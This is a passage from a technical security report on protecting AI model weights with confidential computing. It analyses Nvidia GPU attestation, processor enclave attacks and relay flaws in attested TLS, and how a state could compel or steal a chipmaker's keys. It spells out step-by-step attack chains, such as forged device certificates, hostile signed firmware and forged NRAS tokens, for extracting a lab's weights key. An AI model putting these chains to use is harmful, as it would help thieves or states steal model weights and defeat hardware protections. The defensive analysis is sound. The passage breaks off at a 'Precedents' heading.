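The attack became public on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers had told Nvidia in June and that Nvidia acknowledged the issue.

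The vendors have a point, because they designed these server products for data centres whose operators keep attackers away from the hardware, and they published that condition before the attack. Intel also used the weaker encryption so that it could protect more memory. Its older design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack but protected only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version can protect a terabyte. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in current processors.

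But customers often buy confidential computing so they don't have to trust the operator, and the staff who repair the lab's leased machines have the access the vendors exclude. The attestation report doesn't show whether the building meets the vendors' condition.

### Joining the two reports

The obvious repair is to tie the evidence from the processor and the GPU together. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes an attempt to do this on Google Cloud, with Intel processors and H100s. Intel's combined attestation did not work there at the time, so the security company's testers chained the checks by hand:

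1. A server program inside the confidential virtual machine generates a key pair and a certificate for it.
2. The processor's report includes a hash of that certificate and the client's nonce.
3. The client checks the report, then opens an encrypted connection and makes sure that the server presents the same certificate.
4. Over this connection, the client asks the server to attest the GPU and return the result.

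The client therefore knows that the GPU result came from the virtual machine it has checked. But the chain depends entirely on step 2, because someone with an extracted Intel key could put any hash into a forged processor report and supply a GPU result from anywhere.

Work on a common format began later. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, propose a single result that covers an Intel processor, the virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's cloud. The proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. It has a field for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The relying party should release its secrets only if the verifier has established that the components are bound.

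This field would give the lab's key server a definite value to check, but it is optional, and the draft defines the value's format more fully than the method for determining it. Kostal and colleagues assume that the hardware stays the same after setup. If someone plugs in another GPU, the old result no longer holds, so the platform has to block such changes. They also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. A large model split across eight GPUs depends on this sharing, so the draft's basic case doesn't cover much of what the lab wants to do.

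Newer hardware could make the binding stronger. Gu and colleagues explain that with Trusted I/O, the link-encryption scheme planned for Blackwell, the processor's memory-management hardware would let only devices assigned to a virtual machine reach that machine's private memory. The scheme was not yet in use when they wrote, and the Blackwell example in the draft by Kostal and colleagues still lists the older bounce-buffer mode. No public evidence shows that any Nvidia GPU's own report identifies the virtual machine it serves. Even with Trusted I/O, the lab would rely on the processor's attestation to learn which GPU is assigned to the virtual machine, and someone with an extracted processor key can forge that attestation.

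AI chips often depend on the processor for security. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for protecting accelerators and found that 42 rely heavily on the processor's protections. Most of the 51 also lack security features that the researchers consider essential for correct attestation.

### The connection between the lab and the machine

Even if the lab has valid evidence about the right machine, it still has to send the secret there, usually over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Attested TLS adds an attestation report so the client can tell whether the encrypted connection ends inside a protected machine. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research showing that this check can fail.

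*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an internet draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), examines designs that attest during the handshake, while the two sides are still setting up the connection. The server typically generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its report. An attacker who obtains the private key can fetch a genuine report from the server, pass it to the client and complete the connection in the server's place. The client then sends its data to the attacker, who can decrypt it.

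Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, to model seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and found that all seven allowed a relay. They propose attesting after the handshake, with a report that depends on the connection's shared secret. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the server, each with its own secret, so a report made for one doesn't match the other.

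Sardar and colleagues first disclosed the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and it received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in March 2026. The news report mentions the entry alongside Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. But *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* (2026), the page for the entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers a different product, Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. Edgeless published an advisory on 29 July, six days after the proponents of a draft standard with the same weakness withdrew the draft. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered the Edgeless and Meta systems vulnerable.

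How serious this is depends on how easily an attacker can get the temporary key. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that, against well-built protocols, this requires a physical attack, so evidence that a trustworthy organisation controls the machine would also prevent relays. The argument excludes, by assumption, software bugs and unknown flaws in the protected system. NIST's page lists side channels as another way to extract the key, along with transient execution attacks, which exploit traces that a processor leaves when it runs instructions ahead of time. Sardar and colleagues add poor random numbers as a possible cause, since some Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Fixing the protocol is therefore safer than relying on evidence of who controls the machine.

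Sardar and colleagues also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10, while TEE.fail has no score. The comparison is not very informative, since TEE.fail lacks a score mainly because vendors exclude physical attacks, rather than because anyone judged that it does little harm.

None of this breaks the GPU's signature, but a valid GPU report doesn't help if the model's key goes to someone else. The lab should therefore find out whether its key server attests before or after the connection is complete.

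### Where the machine is

A client can also reach the wrong data centre even when every report is genuine. Sardar (2025) pointed out in a talk that the measurements don't cover a server's hostname, so if a client relies on attestation alone, an attacker can redirect it to another machine running the same software. The formal analysis in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found such diversion attacks in an Intel protocol and a draft standard. Sardar proposes keeping the ordinary certificate that authenticates the server's name and adding attestation to it.

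A server's name doesn't show where the server is. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach observe that attestation gives evidence of what code is running but not of where it is running. They use "Proof of Cloud" to mean cryptographic proof that the hardware sits in a facility run by an identifiable provider. Several schemes aim at this or something close to it.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What the verifier checks | Main limitation |
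|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | A signing key tied to that provider | AMD processors only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The machine's owner | The processor's identifier against the owner's signed statement | Tied to Intel, and leaves out the host's software |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Measurements from the TPM against those from the virtual machine | More complex, and exposed to flaws in the TPM |
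| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | The processor's identifier against a shared registry | Costly registration and a majority vote for each addition |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The processor's identifier against the organisation's certificate | Depends on the organisation's physical security |

Most of these amount to lists of known machines. Such lists are effective against the TEE.fail attack because Intel's certificate ties an extracted key to the chip it came from. An attacker who opens a server at home can forge everything else in a report, but the report will still carry the identifier of that server's processor. If the identifier is not on the list, the verifier rejects the report, so the attacker would have to reach a listed machine.

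A list is also quick to check. In Sakurai's prototype, the comparison added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of an Intel report. In DCEA's measurements, a signed statement took 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. But DCEA also checks the hypervisor, and it uses time limits to expose evidence relayed over a long distance.

A list records where machines were when somebody last checked. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe an operator who removes an endorsed machine from the facility. The machine keeps its identifier and still passes until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

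These limits are a problem for the lab because the data centre would normally be the company vouching for the machines, and its staff are the people the lab is trying to guard against. A list protects the lab from everyone else who owns an Intel server, but not from an insider at the data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think that POE may be enough for an ordinary cloud service, where one company runs everything and customers can rely on contracts and courts. Contracts and courts offer less protection if the insider works for a foreign intelligence service.

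These schemes also identify processors, not GPUs. The lab can keep its own list of GPU identifiers, but that doesn't prove that a listed GPU is connected to a listed processor. Someone with a key from one listed processor could relay reports from a listed GPU in the next rack.

### Which model is running

The GPU's report contains no measurement of the model, the program that runs it or the data it processes. In the running example, the report couldn't include a measurement of the model anyway, because the weights stay encrypted until the GPU has passed attestation.

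The lab has to get this assurance from the processor, which measures the virtual machine's starting contents and keeps further registers for what loads during boot. To test whether a customer could predict these values, CENSUS built an Ubuntu system image, calculated what the registers should contain and launched the image on Google Cloud. One boot register matched, but the testers did not calculate another because it varies in ways that are harder to reproduce. They could also confirm the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware with a tool from Google, but they could not read the firmware's source code because Google did not provide it.

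If the measured image contains the lab's own program, which accepts only one encrypted model, the lab can reasonably conclude that this model will run, provided the program works as intended. If the image instead lets an administrator log in and start something else, the measurements taken at boot will be the same whatever the administrator does later.

The image must also include a trustworthy GPU driver. CENSUS recommends protecting the driver with measures such as dm-verity, a Linux feature that detects changes to files on a disk.

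### Genuine firmware can have flaws

When a measurement matches, the lab knows that it has the firmware Nvidia published. The lab still doesn't know whether that firmware has a serious bug, because a program's hash is equally valid either way.

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in a genuine H100 running Nvidia's software. They traced six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The contents of commands to the GPU System Processor were encrypted, but the host could read much of the accompanying bookkeeping data. By changing that data, an attacker might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. How long a memory transfer took gave hints about its size. When the GPU wiped memory, the completion signal was unprotected, so a hostile host could tamper with it.

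None of these findings let the researchers read a model's weights, and signatures would still stop an attacker from inserting altered commands in several places. But the weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. Gu and colleagues could not rate the security of this traffic, the only kind they were unable to rate, because CUDA's main components are closed source. They inferred how CUDA probably protects the data by looking at which keys it requested and which encryption functions it called. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

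Relying parties also have to decide which known flaws they will tolerate. The sample result from Kostal and colleagues has an overall status of "affirming", the favourable verdict, even though it lists the Intel platform as "OutOfDate" with two security advisories. The GPU's part is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for the fuses and some of the firmware. The sample is clearly an illustration, since it labels the same GPU as both Hopper and Blackwell silicon, but a policy based only on the overall status would release the model's key here. The lab's key server should therefore also set minimum versions.

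### Functions that no measurement covers

A measurement can cover only data the chip can read, which doesn't include its own circuits. Two chips with different circuits could run the same firmware and give identical measurements, so the report can't rule out a hidden function in the hardware. Even an honest vendor could accidentally leave a diagnostic feature enabled or overlook a hidden function in a component that another company designed.

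The nearest thing to public evidence on this is a scan of a protected H100, in which Gu and colleagues found 1,042 readable register locations. Nvidia has said that a limited set of registers stays accessible for managing the GPU, but only a few appear in its open-source code. Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

The host can probably reach more than this count includes. A readable register containing zero looked the same as a blocked one, and the scan did not test whether the host could write to any of the locations. But a readable register is not necessarily dangerous. For example, one register the researchers identified shows the host when the GPU logs a memory fault, which they consider a low risk because such faults are rare. Outsiders know only the address and value of most of the others.

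## What each of the vendor's keys and services would let an attacker do

A report can pass every check and still be false if an attacker controls one of Nvidia's keys or services. Some would let the attacker fake a GPU that doesn't exist, others would let them run hostile firmware on a real one, and a few are of little use without a second key.

The table covers these points of control one at a time, assuming that the attacker wants the lab's weights and that the lab follows Nvidia's checking procedure in full. "Host control" means control of the software that runs the leased servers. The data centre's administrators have it, and an intruder might get it remotely.

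| What the attacker controls | False statement that becomes believable | Further access needed | Can it expose the weights? | Trace | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root CA key | Any device is a genuine Nvidia GPU | Host control | Yes | A certificate missing from Nvidia's records | New root in every verifier, new upper certificates |
| Intermediate or factory CA key | The same, for products under that CA | Host control | Yes | A certificate missing from Nvidia's records | Revoke the CA and recertify its GPUs |
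| Copy of a device identity key | The attacker's device is one particular GPU | Host control | Yes | One identity in two places, or a changed attestation key | Revoke the certificate and replace the GPU |
| Firmware-signing key | Nvidia approved this firmware | Host control, and usually a false reference file | Yes, in that combination | The signed firmware and its unfamiliar measurement | A spare key in the chip, if there is one, or new chips |
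| RIM-signing key | These measurements belong to good firmware | A way to deliver the file, and bad firmware that the GPU accepts | Not alone | A signed file that other customers don't have | Revoke the certificate, reissue files, clear caches |
| Revocation service | A withdrawn certificate is good, or a good one withdrawn | Another stolen key | Not alone | Signed responses that contradict Nvidia's records | New responder key, though the old one may work until it expires |
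| NRAS token-signing key | Nvidia checked this GPU and it passed | Host control | Yes, if the lab relies on NRAS | A token with no matching request at Nvidia | New key, once key servers stop accepting the old one |
| Chip design | The chip isolates memory and guards its keys | Access years earlier, then a way to use the hidden function | Yes | Extra circuits in the chips | New chips |

An attacker who can also forge the processor's attestation, as in TEE.fail, may be able to obtain the weights key on a machine outside the lab's data centre, without controlling a host inside it. The last column covers only the attestation system, because repairing it would not recover stolen weights.

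### A false device with a real certificate

A program that imitates a GPU normally fails because its key has no certificate from Nvidia. A thief with the right CA key can supply one. Suppose the attacker has *p*, the private key of the provisioner CA, which certifies individual GPUs. On an ordinary computer, they generate a false identity key pair (*d*′, *D*′) and a false attestation key pair (*a*′, *A*′). The imitation then needs three signatures:

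- Device identity certificate: Sign(*p*, *D*′)
- Attestation certificate: Sign(*d*′, *A*′ ‖ *f*)
- Report: Sign(*a*′, *n* ‖ *M* ‖ *o*)

The nonce *n* comes from the key server. The attacker can copy the firmware identifier *f*, the measurements *M* and the metadata *o* from a real GPU's report. All three signatures verify, and the forged chain ends at the genuine root, so checking it against the verifier's own stored copy of the root doesn't help.

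For making a false GPU, the provisioner key is therefore as useful to an attacker as the root key. The root key would stay useful for longer, because Nvidia can revoke a provisioner's certificate but no higher authority can revoke the root.

The provisioner key is probably easier to steal than the root key. A root key can stay offline except when it occasionally signs a new CA certificate, whereas a provisioner key has to be available whenever the factory certifies GPUs. If the GPU scheme resembles the one Nvidia describes for the TPMs in its switch trays, there are several provisioner CAs at its manufacturing sites. An attacker who can submit requests to a factory's CA might not need to copy its key, because they could have the CA certify a key that was never inside a chip. This would work even if a hardware security module protected the CA's own key perfectly.

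An attacker with a copy of one GPU's identity key *d* could impersonate only that GPU, but the forgery would be harder to detect. In the design that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, the identity key signs the attestation certificate, so the attacker could certify their own attestation key without the chip's other secrets. Nvidia says that only the attesting components in its GB200 switch trays hold their private keys, but this claim covers a different product and customers can't check it.

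The lab's list of leased GPUs helps only if it contains the GPUs' public identity keys. Identifiers are not enough, because someone with a CA key can put any identifier into a false certificate. That forger can't sign with a listed key, so a list of keys would stop them, but it would not stop a thief with a copy of *d*.

The lab could also guard against that thief by recording each GPU's public attestation key. That key changes only with the firmware, so a new key without an update would be a warning sign. This works only if the thief lacks the fused secret used to derive the key, and it is unclear whether that secret is separate from *d*. The lab would also have to update its records after each firmware release.

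### From the false device to the weights key

Suppose a state has a provisioner key and an accomplice who administers the lab's servers. If the lab's 10,000 GPUs sit in servers of eight, the state needs only one of the 1,250 servers.

1. The accomplice connects a confidential virtual machine to eight false devices instead of eight GPUs. Each has a real certificate and the identifier of a GPU on the lab's list.
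2. The virtual machine starts the lab's own software and asks for the weights key. The processor is genuine, and so is its attestation.
3. The key server sends a nonce, and the false devices return reports with the correct measurements.
4. The verifier finds a valid certificate chain, a fresh nonce and matching measurements. Unless Nvidia has noticed the theft, it finds no revocation either.
5. The key server releases the key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the false devices.

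Encryption on the PCIe link doesn't prevent this, because the false devices are at the other end of the link and have the session keys.

The hard part is building the devices, which have to behave enough like Nvidia GPUs for the driver to finish its set-up and load the model. Much of that behaviour is proprietary, but the kernel driver's source code is public, and a state that has penetrated Nvidia may have the remaining details. The devices don't need to run the model, so they can stop working once they have the weights, and one failed server out of 1,250 is unlikely to cause alarm. With a single false device among eight, the attacker would get roughly an eighth of an evenly divided model and could repeat the attack to get the rest.

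The revocation check may expose the forgery, depending on which records the service consults. Nexus, which makes certificate software, explains in its manual that an OCSP answer of "good" doesn't necessarily mean the CA ever issued the certificate. A service that consults only a list of revoked certificates would answer "good" for a forgery. One that consults a list of issued certificates could answer "unknown", and the verifier could refuse the device. The rules for public website certificates discourage "good" answers for unissued serial numbers, and in some cases forbid them, but those rules don't cover Nvidia's devices. Nvidia lists "unknown" as a possible answer without explaining when its service gives it. Customers have good reason to ask, since checking against a list of issued certificates is an easy defence against a stolen CA key.

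A thief with the provisioner CA's key could get around this defence if that CA certifies its own revocation responder, as the CA in Nvidia's sample does. The thief could certify another responder and use it to sign "good" answers for the false devices. They would also have to get those answers to the verifier. The service uses an encrypted web connection, so they would need to impersonate Nvidia's web address or control the verifier's settings. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* documents a setting that changes the address the verification software queries. These requirements are a real obstacle when the verifier is on the lab's premises.

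When customers use NRAS, Nvidia could also notice one GPU identity in two places, or a certificate it never issued, from the data it collects on each request. It deletes the data once it no longer needs them to run, secure and debug the service. A lab that verifies locally gives up most of this oversight and should keep its own copies of the certificates and reports.

### A genuine GPU with hostile firmware

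An attacker with the firmware-signing key could run altered firmware on the real GPUs. Gu and colleagues found that the driver loads some of the GPU's firmware through memory that the host can alter. The signature check prevents the host from substituting its own version. Their threat model also includes attackers who rewrite the firmware in the GPU's flash memory. Firmware substituted in either way would start if it had a valid signature.

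Some boards have an external root of trust, which would help if its check and the GPU's own check relied on different signing keys held by different parties. If both checks accept the same key, an attacker who steals it can pass both.

Hostile firmware that starts on the GPU must still pass attestation. If the GPU measures it correctly, the reported value *m*\* won't be among the reference values, and the verifier will reject it. The firmware could avoid this if it could falsify its own measurement, but a design can prevent that, as Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network card shows. Like BlueField-3, the card certifies its firmware in two stages at each boot. As long as each stage is measured before it runs, hostile firmware could falsify the measurements of what starts after it but not its own.

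On the H100, one processor reads the identity key. If changeable firmware on that processor can use the key freely, hostile firmware could certify false measurements of itself. A careful design would block access to the key before any such firmware starts, but outsiders can't tell whether the H100 does this.

An attacker who can't falsify the measurement can change what the verifier compares it with. This takes the RIM-signing key. The attacker signs a new reference file that adds *m*\* to the values allowed at position *i*:

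*R*′[*i*] = *R*[*i*] ∪ {*m*\*}

The hostile firmware now passes attestation. Every unmodified GPU still passes too, because the attacker has removed nothing, so there is no failed check that might prompt an investigation.

An attacker with the RIM-signing key could restore approval for an old firmware version with a known flaw, provided that Nvidia signed that version and hasn't blocked it with fuses. The attacker would also have to deliver the false RIM file through Nvidia's RIM service, a customer's cache or the network. The key alone can't make a GPU run unsigned firmware.

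Keeping the two powers separate therefore has some value. Nvidia signs reference files for its GPUs and networking products under a separate root, so an attacker who steals one set of keys doesn't automatically get the other. The separation wouldn't stop a government that can give Nvidia orders. The government could have hostile code put into an ordinary release, and Nvidia's usual process would sign the firmware and publish its measurements.

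In the running example, the accomplice installs the hostile firmware on one server and restarts it. The eight GPUs are genuine, so they pass even if the lab has recorded their public keys. They sign the nonce and report their true measurements. The verifier finds *m*\* among the allowed values, and the key server releases the key. The virtual machine then sends the weights to the GPUs, where they must be unencrypted for the computation. The hostile firmware leaves the GPU memory open to the host instead of hiding it, so the accomplice can copy the weights while the model keeps running normally.

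The lab could catch this version of the attack with a stricter rule than Nvidia's. It could accept only the measurements of a firmware version it has tested, and investigate any GPU whose measurements differ from those of the other 9,999. This would expose a special build on one server, although some differences would have innocent causes, such as a memory repair on a Hopper GPU.

This rule fails if the hostile code is in the release that everybody gets, because the lab would then have tested and approved it. But a general release is riskier for the attacker, because any of thousands of customers might examine it, and copies stay in archives around the world with a valid Nvidia signature as evidence of their origin.

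The two attacks need different remedies. Having someone besides Nvidia certify each GPU's key could expose a fake device, but it wouldn't protect against malicious firmware on a genuine GPU. For that, someone besides Nvidia needs to examine the firmware or help control which versions the chip will run. Neither remedy helps if the chip's design is malicious.

A hidden function in the circuits could do what hostile firmware does without producing an unfamiliar measurement. The attacker would need access to the design long before the lab leases any hardware, and later a way to trigger the function and collect the data. The same circuits would probably go into every chip of that model, including those the attacker's own country buys. Finding the function could take laboratory equipment and a good idea of what to look for.

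### A forged pass from NRAS

Forging an NRAS token is the easiest of these attacks. Nvidia specifies that the token contains an overall result of true or false, so someone with the signing key can write "true" and copy in the nonce and any identifiers the key server expects. They don't need a certificate for a fake GPU, a reference file or signed firmware. A lab that follows Nvidia's instructions for Trustee is exposed to this attack, because following them means connecting Trustee's key server to NRAS.

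The attacker might not need the signing key. Nvidia provides the public key for checking tokens at a web address under its own domain. Anyone who controls that address, or can impersonate it to the key server, could supply a different public key and sign tokens with the matching private one. The lab could prevent this by storing Nvidia's key and treating any change as suspicious. Running NRAS in an enclave doesn't prevent this attack, because a key server that checks only a token's signature would also accept tokens signed outside the enclave.

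Nvidia also decides what counts as a pass. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, NRAS used to accept reference files whose certificates were on hold, a status that Nvidia uses to mark pre-release drivers. On 5 December 2024, it began to reject them unless the customer opts in. This was a sensible change that made the check stricter, but it let Nvidia change the policy of any customer that looked only at the overall result, and a future change could loosen the check.

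Local verification removes all these risks, because the lab no longer relies on the token key, the web address that supplies it or the rules that NRAS applies. It doesn't stop any of the other attacks in the table. A verifier on the lab's own premises would still accept the false device, because its certificate is valid, and the hostile firmware, because the reference file allows it.

### When the revoker is the attacker

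Revocation is the standard response to a stolen key, but an attacker can use the key before revocation takes effect. Nvidia's software can store a certificate's "good" status for the full day that the status is valid, or for a shorter time that the customer sets. If Nvidia revokes a certificate at noon, a verifier that stored its status at 11 a.m. might keep accepting the certificate for another 23 hours. A single wrong pass is enough for the key server to release the weights key, and revocation can't recall that key.

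Someone who steals the key that signs the answers can extend this period by signing "good" answers for certificates under that CA until the responder's three-year certificate expires. Nvidia could end this early by revoking the CA, but then every other certificate from that CA would fail as well.

The thief could also sign "revoked" answers for honest GPUs. This wouldn't expose any weights, but the lab's servers couldn't get the key when they restarted, which might be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a competitor's work.

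All of this assumes that Nvidia wants to revoke. If a state has ordered the company to certify a false device, the company can't be expected to revoke the certificate. The responder will return "good" with a valid signature, and the customer has no second source to compare it with. Checking the root certificate's status doesn't help either, because any statement that the root is no longer valid needs a signature from someone the verifier trusts, and that trust starts with the root. The warning would have to come from outside the system, for example in a security advisory, and the lab would have to act on it by hand.

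### Why recovery is slow

A company that loses a signing key can generate a new one in seconds, but replacing the old key takes longer, mostly because equipment depends on it.

The CA keys are easier to replace. If the root key were stolen, Nvidia could create a new one and use it to recertify its existing intermediate CA. The H100's three upper certificates come from the driver, so a software update could deliver the new ones, and the GPUs' own certificates could stay as they are. But every verifier must also drop the old root, and it will accept forgeries until it does. Verifiers at sites with no outside connection may be the last to change.

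A stolen provisioner key is harder to revoke because it signed every GPU certificate that the provisioner issued, so revoking it makes honest GPUs fail attestation too. If one provisioner certified all 10,000 of the lab's GPUs, they would all fail at once. Nvidia keeps the public identity keys and could certify them again, but it would have to deliver a new certificate for each GPU. On the ConnectX-9, the device's own certificate is in write-protected memory, while the three above it are part of the firmware image. If Nvidia's GPUs work in a similar way, replacing each GPU's own certificate could be the hardest step. Nvidia would also have a reason to hesitate before revoking the key, since doing so could disable many customers' machines.

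The firmware-signing key is harder to replace because the chip itself checks its signatures. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *T-Edge*, describe the usual arrangement, using chips that combine an Arm processor with programmable circuits. During provisioning, someone writes a hash *H* of the vendor's public key *K* permanently into the device. At each start, code in read-only memory accepts the firmware *F* with signature *s* only if

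Hash(*K*) = *H* and Verify(*K*, *F*, *s*) = yes

Nvidia's GPUs presumably do something similar. Nobody can change *H* after manufacture, so a thief with the private half of *K* can sign firmware that the chip will accept for as long as it is in use. The fuses that block old firmware may not help, because if they work by version number, the thief can give the hostile firmware a higher number.

A chip can be designed to handle the loss of a key, with hashes of several spare keys and fuses that disable the lost one. Whether a GPU has these features is among the most useful questions a buyer can ask. Without them, the lab has to wait for new chips. Nvidia would first have to manufacture 10,000 replacement GPUs, and technicians would then need 25 days to refit the lab's 1,250 servers at 50 servers a day.

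Firmware updates can also leave old identities available. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an open hardware industry group, distinguishes between deactivating a certificate and revoking it. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom contributed to the specification. A device's certificate can become inactive when its firmware changes, but it becomes usable again if someone restores the old firmware. Withdrawing it permanently takes a separate revocation list. An administrator with host control may be able to restore the old firmware, so a lab that relies on an update to retire a bad identity should make sure its verifier also rejects the old certificate.

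### If the signature algorithm fails

An attacker who could calculate the keys wouldn't have to steal them. Nvidia's device certificates and its sample revocation response use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, with the standard P-384 curve and the SHA-384 hash function. The H100's firmware loader is signed with RSA instead.

In ECDSA, the private key is a large number *d*, and the public key is a point on the curve,

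*D* = *d* · *G*

where *G* is a fixed point that everybody knows. Calculating *D* from *d* is easy. The scheme is secure only while nobody can work backwards from *D* to *d*. A large enough quantum computer could do this with Shor's algorithm, a method from 1994 that also breaks RSA, and a mathematical advance might do it sooner.

The immediate effect would be the same as theft of the root key, because every verifier has the root's public key. But the attacker would also get the identity and attestation keys of any GPU whose certificate they had seen, which would make the lab's lists of public keys useless. Nvidia couldn't fix this by revoking certificates, since the attacker could forge the revocation responses. With RSA broken as well, they could sign firmware. SHA-384 would hold up much better, so a lab could still compare a firmware file with a hash it had recorded earlier.

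NIST published its first signature standards designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024. Nvidia's documentation for GB200 switch trays, last updated in March 2026, lists ECDSA with P-384 as the only signature algorithm for all five attesting components. The documentation describes existing hardware and doesn't show what Nvidia plans for later products.

A move to new algorithms has to begin in the chip's design, because the signature-checking code in read-only memory can't be updated. A buyer should therefore ask when the firmware signatures, the device identity keys and the certificates above them will each move. If Nvidia changed only the certificates, an attacker who can break the old algorithms could still forge firmware.

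A forged signature is useful only after the signature algorithm fails, so it can't undo a check that the lab made years before. But an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. If the key server sends the weights key over a connection that a future quantum computer could break, someone who records that connection and the encrypted weights may eventually be able to read the model. The lab can avoid this part of the problem without waiting for Nvidia, by using a quantum-resistant key exchange for that connection today.

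## How a state could gain control of a chipmaker's keys

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported any misuse of Nvidia's attestation keys, by a state or anyone else. This is only mildly reassuring, because a false device certificate passes the same checks as a real one, so a victim would probably not see a failed check. Customers have also been able to attest Nvidia GPUs for only a few years.

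States have taken control of other trusted companies' keys and products. A state can do this in four ways: order the company to help, make a secret deal with it, break into its network, or recruit someone with access, either at the company or at a site where keys are put into chips. Which of these a state can use with Nvidia depends largely on where Nvidia's people and suppliers are.

| State | Hold over Nvidia or its suppliers | Most plausible routes |
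|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's headquarters and senior staff | Legal order, secret cooperation |
| Taiwan | TSMC's chip factories, and companies that assemble boards and servers | Legal order to a supplier, access to a factory |
| Israel | The teams that design much of Nvidia's networking hardware | Legal order to staff, recruitment |
| United Kingdom | Legal notices that can reach foreign companies | Legal order, intrusion |
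| China | Staff, customers and suppliers on its territory | Intrusion, recruitment, pressure on suppliers |

The opportunities in the table are inferred from geography and law, and aren't evidence that any of these governments has tried to gain control of the keys. Taiwan's position is easy to underrate because the keys that certify individual GPUs may be in factories, as the names of Nvidia's certificates suggest. A government with such a factory on its soil might not need anyone in California to cooperate. Russia has no comparable leverage and would have to rely on intrusion or recruiting insiders.

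### What the law lets a government demand

The wording of American surveillance law reaches beyond the telephone companies that Congress mainly had in mind. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a secret court can approve surveillance of a foreign power or its agents. The court's order can direct a carrier, landlord, custodian "or other specified person" to provide whatever information, facilities or technical assistance the surveillance needs, and to keep the surveillance secret. The wording implies that this person already provides some service to the target, as Nvidia does when a customer uses NRAS. Section 702 of the act allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. It applies to communication service providers, a category that Congress widened in 2024 to include many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores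 communications. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and each renewal can change its reach.

The All Writs Act of 1789, which is older and much vaguer, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that such an order could make a telephone company help with an investigation. The company must not be too remote from the case, and the burden on it must be reasonable.

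In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, serve a technical capability notice on a telecommunications operator. The notice requires the operator to build or maintain the ability to assist the authorities, who need a separate warrant to use it. It can require the operator to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. Companies outside the UK can also receive a notice, and no recipient may reveal one without permission. The act defines operators broadly enough that the provider of an online service such as NRAS might count, but it is harder to fit a company that only sells chips into the definition.

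The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Britain had served such a notice on Apple over encrypted backups. Apple withdrew the feature from British users instead of weakening it. Nvidia could likewise withdraw a cloud service, but not the GPUs it has already sold.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help without first going to court. The law is short and general, and lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend outside China and whether they could oblige a company to plant a backdoor. Nvidia is not a Chinese company, so in practice the pressure would fall on its staff and suppliers in China.

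### Orders to sign something false

In February 2016, a magistrate ordered Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system without the limits on guessing passcodes, so that the FBI could get into the phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI couldn't write this software itself, because an iPhone runs only an operating system that Apple has signed. The case is the closest an American court has come to deciding whether a company must sign something against its will. Apple objected that the order was too burdensome and that it violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. In March the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled. A magistrate in Brooklyn had meanwhile refused a related request, but that one concerned unlocking a phone with existing tools.

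The order to Apple resembles an order to sign hostile GPU firmware. In both cases the signature means that the company approved the code, which is true in a narrow sense even if the company signed unwillingly. The reference file isn't plainly false either, because Nvidia decides which measurements count as good.

An order to certify a GPU that doesn't exist would require Nvidia to state falsely that a key sits inside a chip it made. American courts have been wary of forcing people to state things they don't believe since at least 1943, when the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not make children salute the flag. No American court appears to have ruled on a compelled false certificate, so a government lawyer with a choice would probably ask for the firmware instead.

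The British act's list of possible obligations doesn't mention false statements, but the list is open-ended, so the act doesn't settle whether a company could be required to make them. Australia's 2018 assistance law is more explicit. It lets an agency ask a company to conceal a covert operation, but that item excludes making false or misleading statements. Whether a digital signature counts as a statement would still be open to argument.

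### Precedents

States and criminals have gained control of keys, certificates and designs that many customers relied on. Each case below resembles a different part of Nvidia's system, though none involved a GPU.

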